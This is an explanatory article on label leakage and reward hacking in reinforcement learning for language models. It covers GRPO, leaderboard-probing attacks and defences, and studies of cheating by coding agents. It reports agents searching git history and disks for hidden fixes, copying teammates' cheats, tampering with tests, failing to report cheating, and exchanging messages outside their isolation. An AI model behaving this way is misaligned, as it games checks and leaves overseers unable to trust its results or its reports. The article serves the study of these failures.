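# Label leakage into training rewards, and keeping reward design separate from the learning method

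## What is a label, what is a reward, and when does one leak into the other?

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer to one question. Label leakage happens when a model gets information about labels in a way that won't be available once the model is in use. Its score can then rise without the model getting better at the task. This has long been a problem for researchers who predict diseases or wars from data. It takes a particular form in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a number called the reward, which somebody has to compute from the labels.

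For a model learning arithmetic, a question might be 17 × 24, with the label 408. The model is the learner, the thing whose behaviour training changes. An answer key stores the labels for all the questions, and a scorer (a program, another model or a person) compares the learner's output with the key and issues the reward. In programming tasks, a test suite, which is a set of automatic checks that a program must pass, replaces the answer key. The trainers also have a held-out set of questions, which they leave out of training and use only to measure what the learner has learned.

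### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and its parameters determine how probable each next token is. In training, the learner receives the question and writes some working and a final number. Suppose it multiplies 7 by 4, writes down the 8 but doesn't carry the 2, and so gets 48 instead of 68. It then adds 340 and answers 388. The scorer compares this number with the 408 in the key and gives a reward of 0 because they don't match. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable and those of badly rewarded answers less probable. The learner never sees the key, and in the simplest version it doesn't see the word "wrong" either, because the reward acts only on its parameters.

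*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its scorer for GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the label, giving a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models. It says the check is exact in mathematics and code, but that nearly everywhere else trainers rely on a proxy such as a rubric or a learned judge.

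### What the algorithm does with the reward

A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network. The learner answers the same question several times, and the group's average serves as the standard of comparison. Each answer gets an advantage:

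advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say the learner tries 17 × 24 eight times and two attempts reach 408. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The two right answers are 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below, so the squared differences add up to 1.5. Dividing by 8 gives 0.1875, and the square root is 0.433. A right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies dividing by the full group size. Dividing by 7 instead would change the results only slightly, to +1.62 and −0.54. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and its formula limits how far one update can push a token's probability.

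Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If one of the two successful attempts contains a faulty line and reaches 408 by luck, the faulty line also gets +1.73. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one attempt in eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal fades. For example, a learner that gets 17 × 24 right a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in about one group out of ten.

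### Why the scorer reads the key and the learner need not

*VerifyBench* (2025), a test of scoring systems, writes the reward as a function of the question, the reference answer and the response. The learner receives only the question and supplies the response. Without the reference answer, the scorer cannot determine whether 408 or 388 is correct unless it does the multiplication itself. It could use a calculator for this, though it would then briefly contain the label. Some tasks need no stored answer. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* came with a rule that the response had to satisfy, and a program checked the rule.

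Trainers can hide the answer key from the learner, but the reward will still reveal some information about it, because a reward that teaches multiplication has to vary with the label. If a scorer gave 388 and 408 the same reward whatever the label was, nothing would push the learner towards either. When the question is 17 × 24, a score of 1 for 408 reveals the answer, while a score of 0 for 388 rules out only that number. A yes-or-no score can never convey more than one bit, but the information accumulates over repeated attempts. Some of the GSM8K experiments in *Tulu 3* ran about 100,000 attempts over 7,473 questions, or roughly 13 passes through the same labels. A large enough model could in principle learn from scores alone to write 408 after "17 × 24", without doing any arithmetic.

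### Four replies to 388

A reward is one kind of feedback, which is everything the learner receives about its attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of feedback, from a single bit per attempt to a full demonstration of the solution. Written comments fall in between and can locate an error or suggest a fix. Four replies to the answer 388 show how much feedback can differ in content.

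The feedback "wrong" rules out only the answer 388. The learner cannot tell whether it was close or which line of the working contained the mistake. On a true-or-false question, the same feedback would reveal the label.

The comment "Check the carrying" is much more useful. The learner can return to 7 × 4 = 28, carry the 2 to get 68, add 340, and work out 408 itself. The comment does contain information about the label, since few numbers differ from 388 by a single lost carry. But it is useful mostly because checking the carries also helps with other products, whereas knowing 408 does not.

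A careful student could learn from "Expected 408" by noticing that 408 is 20 more than 388 and finding the missing 2 in the tens column. But the reward doesn't require this work. The student gets full marks for writing 408 under the question, with or without a valid multiplication above it.

If the answer key holds a thousand products, a learner with access to the whole key can get full marks by looking them up instead of trying to work them out. If the trainers stored the held-out questions in the same file, testing on those questions won't reveal the problem, because the learner can look up those answers too.

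### When is it leakage?

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives an early and much used definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available". The difficulty is deciding what counts as legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other inputs, whether the patient took drugs for it. A model would not have that information for a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) defines an information leak by timing, as information in the training data that would be missing when doctors apply the model. Its example is a sepsis model whose training data records antibiotics, which may have been given after the diagnosis.

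The same test works for a learner trained by reward. Information leaks if the learner has it in training but won't have it when someone uses the skill. A user who asks for 17 × 24 will not attach "expected 408", so that line is privileged information, and a score earned by copying it doesn't show how well the learner will answer the user. Giving the learner a calculator during training leaks nothing if it will also have one in use. Song and colleagues make this distinction for programming. A model with the right tools can still run its code and read the errors after training, but it usually no longer gets comments from a human reviewer. The same error message may therefore be leakage if the finished product can't run code, but not if it can.

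Taken strictly, the definition counts the reward itself as leakage, because nobody will mark the learner's multiplications after training. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the leakage risk of RLVR as "N/A" in a comparison of training methods. The paper is concerned with self-distillation, in which a model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the answer. After this training, the paper's model referred to a "reference solution" it could not see. Plain RLVR has no such copy to imitate, so the entry is fair for that kind of leakage. Still, it seems better to treat leakage as a matter of degree. Any reward that teaches carries some information about the label, and this becomes a problem when there is enough of it for the learner to raise its score without gaining the skill.

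Leakage also differs from bad scoring. When a label leaks, the answer is correct and the scorer has worked correctly, so inspecting the scorer will not reveal the problem. A scorer that accepts "about 400" has instead rewarded a wrong answer, which is a false positive. A learner that exploits such a gap is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Leakage and reward hacking can overlap, as when a learner searches for the answer file and copies from it.

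### Supervised learning, where showing labels is the method

In supervised learning, trainers show the model the labels on purpose. They present "17 × 24 = 408" and the algorithm raises the probability of those tokens. The model learns directly from the label, without attempting an answer for a scorer to grade. This is harmless as long as nobody treats success on the training examples as evidence of skill, since a lookup table would get all of them right and fail on any multiplication problem it hadn't stored.

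People do make that mistake, and subtler versions of it. Kapoor and Narayanan list the lack of any test set first among their types of leakage, as a textbook case of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. They gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that reported errors affecting 329 papers, and found leakage in every field. When they corrected the leaks in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models no longer appeared to outperform logistic regression, a statistical method decades old.

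Held-out questions also have to differ from the training questions in a way that matters. Testing a model on 24 × 17 after training it on 17 × 24 shows very little about whether it can multiply. CheXNet, a well-known system for reading chest X-rays, was at first developed on data divided by image, so pictures of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that in programming, fresh test cases for an old problem are a weak check, because a program that passes the tests used in training is usually correct and will pass the others too. The paper holds back whole problems instead. This check also fails if the model already met the problems in the text from which it first learned language, a fault known as contamination.

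Training by reward also needs held-out questions, because a rising reward can come from skill or from memory. In *Tulu 3*, the reward on training questions rose steadily. The evidence of skill comes from the separate GSM8K test, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

### Two things that "separation" can mean

Keeping the answer key away from the learner means limiting which files, messages and teachers the learner can draw on. Separating rewards from learning sometimes has another meaning, that the choice of reward should not depend on the learning algorithm. A reward of 1 for answering 408 and 0 for anything else meets that standard, because anyone could write it down before deciding how to train. *Tulu 3* paired a reward of this kind with PPO, and many later projects pair one with GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* describes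 training methods in general by their data source, reward function and algorithm, and under that description one can replace the algorithm without changing the reward.

In practice, designers often propose a reward, train with it, evaluate the resulting behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes this as the usual process. Suppose the arithmetic learner stalls under GRPO because too many groups of eight attempts contain only wrong answers. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each carry written down, so attempts begin to differ in reward and learning picks up. The bonus is now tailored to that algorithm and group size. Under PPO, it might be useless or might lead the learner to write long columns of pointless carries. Experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that designers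 can overfit a reward to one algorithm and its settings.

A team can keep labels from the learner without keeping reward design separate from the learning method, or the reverse. For example, it may withhold the answer key but tune its reward over twenty rounds of GRPO, or it may fix a sound reward in advance but leave the answer file in the learner's working folder. Both separations can also fail together. Some of the automated methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* use the benchmark score to choose between rewards, while others don't. If that benchmark is also used for the final evaluation, its results have already helped to select the reward that trained the learner.

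## How do answer keys and test suites reach a learner?

Labels reach learners by five main routes, which differ in where the label sits. For the learner that has to multiply 17 by 24, they look like this:

| Where the label sits | What the learner sees | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only the question, but earlier training included "17 × 24 = 408" | Recalling 408 |
| Feedback | "Expected 408" after a wrong attempt | Repeating 408 on the next attempt |
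| A teacher's or grader's context | Comments or predictions from a model that has read the key | Writing what the informed model would write |
| State shared between runs | A log in which another run got full marks for 408 | Copying from the log |
| Working environment | The question, and a folder that also holds the key | Searching the folder |

A leak in the environment is usually the easiest to catch, because a record of the run shows the learner opening the file with the answers. If the answer came from training data, the record may show only a correct answer.

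### Answers in the training data

When a test question and its answer appear in earlier training data, the learner can answer the question from memory, even though the prompt looks ordinary. Training by reward can then strengthen that memory, because a correct answer gets the same advantage whether the learner recalled it or worked it out.

Developers can look for test questions in their training data by searching for matching text, but light rewording defeats an exact search. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a widely used set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a training set contained these questions with reordered clauses and a few synonyms, the search would find nothing, yet each reworded question would still have the original's label. A model wouldn't have to store much to benefit. With four options per question in a fixed order, the whole answer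 key is 396 bits, or about 50 bytes. The leak could also be accidental, since developers often use language models to rewrite training text. Deliberate or not, it would make a higher GPQA score poor evidence that the model had got better at chemistry.

Programming tasks have the same problem, because the code they draw on is public. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of such tasks, because of contamination. Some newer collections keep adding new tasks to limit contamination, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

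### Feedback, teachers and shared records

Test software often prints the expected value next to the actual one. A learner that can rerun the tests can collect the expected values and write a program that returns them for those inputs and fails on all others. Gui lists this special-casing among the known ways of hacking a coding reward. Recitation software can leak answers in a similar way if it supplies the word a pupil missed.

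A teacher model that has read the solution can pass on information about it without quoting it. In self-distillation, the learner has to match the teacher's predictions, some of which only make sense for a model that has seen the answer. This is how the model that Yang and colleagues trained came to mention its "reference solution". A grader with access to the answer key can cause a similar leak if it explains its scores. If a learner answers 388 and the grader comments "20 too low", the learner can work out that the label is 408.

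Information can also leak between separate runs, for instance through a shared workspace or message log. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs. The agents had a task with automatic checks and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat marked "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

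A shared record like this can spread a way of passing the check even if it contains no labels, and agents then carry that method over to other tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the resulting attack on another company was mainly an attempt to understand the automatic scorer, not to steal answer keys.

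### Repositories that contain their own solution

Leaks from the working environment are a particular problem in programming tasks because of how developers build them. They take a public repository, which contains a project's code and its history, and pick a bug that was already fixed. They set the code back to the version just before the fix, known as the base commit, and give the learner a description of the bug. The reward comes from hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code.

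Git, the software that keeps most project histories, doesn't delete later versions when someone goes back to an earlier one. Gui explains that they stay in storage, even if no branch points to them any more, until a separate clean-up removes them. The learner may therefore have the correct fix on its own disk, and perhaps the hidden tests too, since programmers often save a fix and its tests together. It is given a bug report and some old code, but it can also look up the fix and copy it, which earns the same reward as working it out.

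This happened in SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports that set the pattern for these tasks, and again in the later SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* adds that training environments for coding agents have the same format. A leak in training matters more than a leak in a benchmark, because the reward for copying also changes the model.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this leak from contamination, since the model doesn't need to have memorised anything. It measures the effect by running a model in the official environment and again in a copy with the same working files but no later history. If the history makes no difference, the model should solve about as many problems in both. Gui cites an analysis by the code editor company Cursor, which found that most of one frontier model's successes came from recovering the existing fix. The model's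 score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the history and the web.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes other shortcuts in coding tasks. An agent may find the finished patch in a file, look up the bug and its fix on the web, or tamper with the tests or their settings. Tampering is reward hacking but not leakage, because the agent learns nothing about the correct fix.

Agents don't always look up the answer when they can. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) gave coding agents web access on SWE-bench tasks, and a manual check found no cases of agents looking up the fixes. Web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls.

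### What models do when the answer isn't there

Gui's November 2026 study tested whether models would look for the answer after the leak had been closed. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM, which are all large open-source projects. Eight models from five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax) tried each task three times with the same tools, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline. Gui removed all later history from the repositories, blocked the network and installed very little other software. The models could read the code but not change it.

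Gui counted three kinds of attempt, from least to most serious: looking for later versions of the project to find the fix, searching git's internal storage for versions that no branch points to, and searching the rest of the disk for newer code or hidden tests. Gui didn't count remembering the fix from training or routine browsing of the project's history.

Nearly every model made such attempts. The FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, which are half of the total, give 80 combinations of model and task. The model made at least one suspicious search in 42 of these, not counting a lookup of installed packages that Gui regards as ordinary work. The two MiniMax models searched in nine of the ten tasks, DeepSeek's model in six, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code in none. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious in any of the 20 tasks.

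The figure of 42 includes every combination in which the model searched in at least one of three attempts, so the share of runs with a search could be as low as 17.5%. The most serious category also includes listing the computer's installed libraries, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. But in 34 of the 80 combinations, the model looked for the project's later history online, in the repository or in git's internal storage, which is harder to explain innocently.

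Models tended to search more on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between attempts at the same task. No model searched when the job was to correct a malformed email address or add a missing file type. Two models searched on an LLVM task where the reward had a standard deviation of 0.70. Three, six and seven models searched on three other FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, with standard deviations of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.03 respectively.

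This measure would count a task as easy even if every attempt failed, because the results wouldn't vary. But it does identify the tasks that matter most for training, since GRPO needs attempts that differ in reward. The tasks a model can learn from are therefore much like the ones on which these models searched for the answer.

Two of the runs show how the searches began. DeepSeek's model was working on a timing bug in the Linux networking code when it guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the developers might have left the later fix in the repository. It looked in several places, found nothing and went back to the task. One of Z.ai's models remembered that FFmpeg had already fixed the bug it was working on, and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the old code.

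The second run also shows a limit of the study. Gui describes the problems as unseen, and they don't appear in the public benchmarks, but their fixes are public and the models may have been trained on them. The read-only setting may also have encouraged searching, since a model that can't edit the code has fewer legitimate ways to test an idea.

### Did leaky training environments teach the habit?

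Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer, and keep using it when the leak is gone. The mechanism is plausible. If the fix is on the disk, an attempt that finds it gets the full reward, while honest attempts at a hard task mostly get nothing, so training makes searching more probable. The models probably had opportunities to learn this, because training environments share a format with benchmarks that leaked. NIST, the US standards agency, also says that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training.

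But Gui didn't train any models or examine how their developers had trained them. The behaviour could instead come from a general tendency to use whatever is available. An engineer with a bug in an old version of Linux would sensibly check whether somebody had already fixed it, and Gui doesn't mention any instruction against doing this. A model could also suspect a leak without having trained in a leaky environment, because people have publicly discussed the one in SWE-bench since 2025.

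Both explanations fit the link between searching and task difficulty. A model might search most on hard tasks because it learned to do so in training, where searching on such tasks raised its reward, or because it turns to other resources when it gets stuck.

The differences between models are better evidence. They all had the same tools and instructions, so the contrast between Claude Opus 4.8 and the MiniMax models presumably comes from training, though it doesn't show which part. Anthropic may have used cleaner environments or penalised cheating when it occurred. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cheating did not track how capable a model was. AISI attributes the cheating to how developers train and align each model. This counts against the idea that searching simply grows with ability,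 but "how developers train" covers much more than leaky environments.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt set out the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from models treating anything not forbidden as allowed. That can't explain all of it, because eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

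A training experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks, leaving the later history in the repositories for one copy and removing it for the other. They would then test both copies in a sealed environment like Gui's. If leaky environments teach the habit, the copy that trained with the history should search much more often. If both copies search equally often, the cause must be something else, perhaps what the model learned before this training.

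Researchers could also vary the kind of shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. If the answer were planted somewhere that training environments had never leaked it, a model that habitually searches only the project history would probably miss it, while a model that uses any available resource would be more likely to find it.

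In Vaid's experiments, agents that had read a record of a successful cheat were about twice as likely as the others to cheat on a new problem, which suggests that experience of a shortcut carries over. But about a third of the others cheated too, and reading a record is only partly analogous to training. Training clearly seems to affect how often models search for answers. Leaky environments are a likely cause, but Gui's results don't establish that.

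### How common is cheating in the newest models?

The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and the others are from the tracker's front page.

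| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

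The four open-weight models in the test, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching Gemini 4 Neon's score. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is clearly meaningful.

These rates cover more than label leakage, because Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer, crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, which involved no answer key, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could score badly without ever looking for a solution file, or look for one and still score well.

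AISI's tests come closer, because their answer is a hidden piece of text. The model has to find this "flag" in a simulated computer system by exploiting a security flaw, and a model that gets it another way hasn't shown the skill. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that five slightly older models cheated at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1%. Gray Swan found a rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, so Gui looks too optimistic in concluding from Claude Opus 4.8's clean results that earlier problems with Claude have been resolved. A model that behaves well in one environment can evidently cheat in another.

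Even a moderate rate of cheating can distort a score, because the cheating is concentrated among the successes. Kouremetis tested models on cybersecurity tasks without instructing them not to cheat. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but cheating played a part in 37.1% of those passes, so they legitimately solved only 26.1% of the tasks. If these passes had been rewarded in training, more than a third of them would have reinforced some form of cheating.

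Developers can't rely on models to report when this happens. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report what they had done.

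## How much of an answer key can scores alone reveal?

Even if the trainers block every other way for the labels to leak, the scores still carry some information about them. This information is usually measured in bits. A score that the learner expected with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so the more surprising the score, the more it conveys.

Stating a label that is equally likely to be any number from 000 to 999 conveys log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. If the learner guesses 388, the reply "wrong" conveys only about 0.0014 bits, because it had a probability of 999 in 1,000. The reply "right" conveys the full 10 bits, as much as printing the label, because only one number is left. A first guess is right only once in 1,000 times, so it gives the learner about 0.011 bits on average.

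These small amounts add up to one bit after 500 different wrong guesses, when half the numbers are left. After 999, only the label is left, so the learner can identify it without ever having guessed right. More detailed replies shorten the search. If the replies are "too high" and "too low", ten guesses are enough. If the score counts correct digits, the learner can vary one digit at a time and identify the label in at most 25 guesses.

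The amount also depends on what the learner already believes. If it gives 408 a one-in-four chance of being correct, "right" conveys 2 bits and "wrong" about 0.4, for an average of 0.8. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a July 2026 post on the blog beren.io, describes a common argument that reinforcement learning can teach a model very little, because it gives one number, often just pass or fail, for an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. That limit does little to protect an answer key, because the label is often short even when the attempt is long.

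### Five labels from five scores

A total score over many questions looks safer than a mark for each one. But suppose a test has five true-or-false questions and the scorer reports only how many answers were right. The learner can start with "true" throughout and then change one answer at a time:

| Answers submitted | Score | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| T T T T T | 3 of 5 | Three labels are "true" |
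| F T T T T | 2 of 5 | The first label is "true" |
| T F T T T | 4 of 5 | The second is "false" |
| T T F T T | 4 of 5 | The third is "false" |
| T T T F T | 2 of 5 | The fourth is "true" |

The first score showed three "true" labels and the learner has found two, so the fifth label must be "true". Its sixth submission will be perfect, even though it hasn't read any of the questions. The key holds five bits, and the first score alone conveys about 2.2 of them on average.

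The same method recovers any number of true-or-false labels from an equal number of exact scores. Some kinds of score reveal more. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), precise scores that depended on the confidence of each prediction were enough to get a perfect result in the first stage of a real competition.

### A majority vote over random answers

Changing one answer at a time fails if the scorer rounds the total. A statistical method doesn't need such precision. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe it for competitions like those on Kaggle, a platform where teams submit predictions for a hidden set of labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. For yes-or-no labels it works like this:

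1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least half.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

With 4,000 labels, a random sheet usually scores within about one percentage point of 50%. The kept sheets average about 50.6%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question. A single sheet reveals almost nothing about the answers, but the errors are independent from sheet to sheet, so in a vote across many sheets they tend to cancel while the slight advantage accumulates.

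Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n labels, the final sheet beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), with probability at least two thirds. The proof assumes that each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one. For 4,000 labels that is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole per cent is no protection. A normal approximation gives a rough idea of the gains, here next to those from testing one answer at a time:

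| Scores received | Majority vote | One answer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 51.3% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| 1,600 | 63.9% | 70.0% |

Four times as many submissions roughly double the majority vote's gain, but the gain doesn't reflect any skill at predicting labels. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 labels determined the public score and another 8,000 stayed hidden. The final answer sheet did well on the public labels but no better than chance on the hidden ones.

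### The Ladder reports only clear improvements

Both methods rely on seeing small differences between scores. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, hides them. The organiser chooses a step size η in advance, and the scorer treats every submission the same way:

1. Compute its error rate on the held-out labels.
2. If this is lower than the best rate reported so far by more than η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
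3. Otherwise, report the old best rate again.

On the five-question test with a step of 20 points, the Ladder reports 60% for the first sheet. It also reports 60% for all four later sheets, because even those that score 80% don't improve on the first by more than 20 points. The learner can't tell these sheets apart, but it can still change two answers at a time. One of the ten possible pairs brings the reported score to 100%, so the Ladder only raises the number of scores needed from five to ten, which is little protection for a key this short.

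With a large held-out set and a suitable step size, the error rate that the Ladder reports stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n held-out examples, the difference is, with high probability, at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows only slowly with k, whereas reporting exact scores allows an error that grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n).

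The theorem assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Later submissions may depend on the earlier reports in any way, but the submitter must have no other information about the held-out set. The theorem covers only the best result so far, so a weaker submission may never get an accurate score.

The proof works by counting the possible sequences of reports. An error rate can't fall by η more than about 1/η times, so the record of reports fits into roughly (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. For k = 1,000 submissions and a step of η = 0.1, this is about 183 bits, whatever the submitter does. This limits how many different submissions could result, so a large enough held-out set is unlikely to give a misleading error rate for any of them.

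However, the guarantee is tight only with a large number of labels. With those settings and 4,000 labels, the formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that the reported rate is within about 25 percentage points of the truth. The practical results were much better. Blum and Hardt tested a version not covered by the theorem, which sets its own step size from the variation between submissions. Its scores stayed close to the truth under a majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

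Someone with several accounts can collect several sets of reports. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of held-out examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a stronger attack on earlier leaderboard algorithms and a new algorithm that is less vulnerable to it.

### The reusable holdout answers from the training data

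Analysts often want to check many things about a model, and the Ladder gives them only a best score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method for this, called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training set and may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

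1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

When the averages agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, because the number in the reply comes from data the analyst already has. The held-out set supplies a number only when the analyst has overfitted, and the noise then limits how much any single held-out example can affect the reply. Differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, relies on the same principle.

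The theorem assumes independent held-out examples from one distribution, queries with values between 0 and 1, and access to the held-out set only through the algorithm. With high probability, every answer is then within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the number of overfitted queries reaches the budget. A query is overfitted if its training average is off by more than half the tolerance. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the budget must grow more slowly than the square of that size.

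Dwork and colleagues show that an analyst can overfit to a held-out set even when the data are purely random. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst chose 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. With ordinary use of the held-out set, the classifier scored over 63% on it. With Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared, and the analyst still found a good classifier in a second experiment where 20 attributes were correlated with the label.

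The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, keeping 1,000 answers within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, would require about 17 million held-out examples. The theorem is more useful for showing how the risk grows than for choosing the size of a test set.

### Repeated testing has done less harm than the theory allows

Researchers have tuned models against the same public test sets for years, a practice that *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes as common. If the worst case were typical, many published gains would be illusory. Two studies from 2019 looked for signs of this.

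*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the pattern across models doesn't fit overfitting. Newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so overfitting should have made their gains shrink on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. For example, one older CIFAR-10 model fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

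Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost exactly reproduce the old ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their new candidate images. The comparison can't rule out some overfitting that affected all models equally, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

Kaggle data avoid the problem of harder images because the platform usually splits one test set at random into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst, it was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most of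 the exceptions had non-random splits or very small test sets, one with 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Results for automatic tuning are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines programs that search for the best training settings, and finds no overfitting to the validation scores in about 60% of runs and at least some in the rest.

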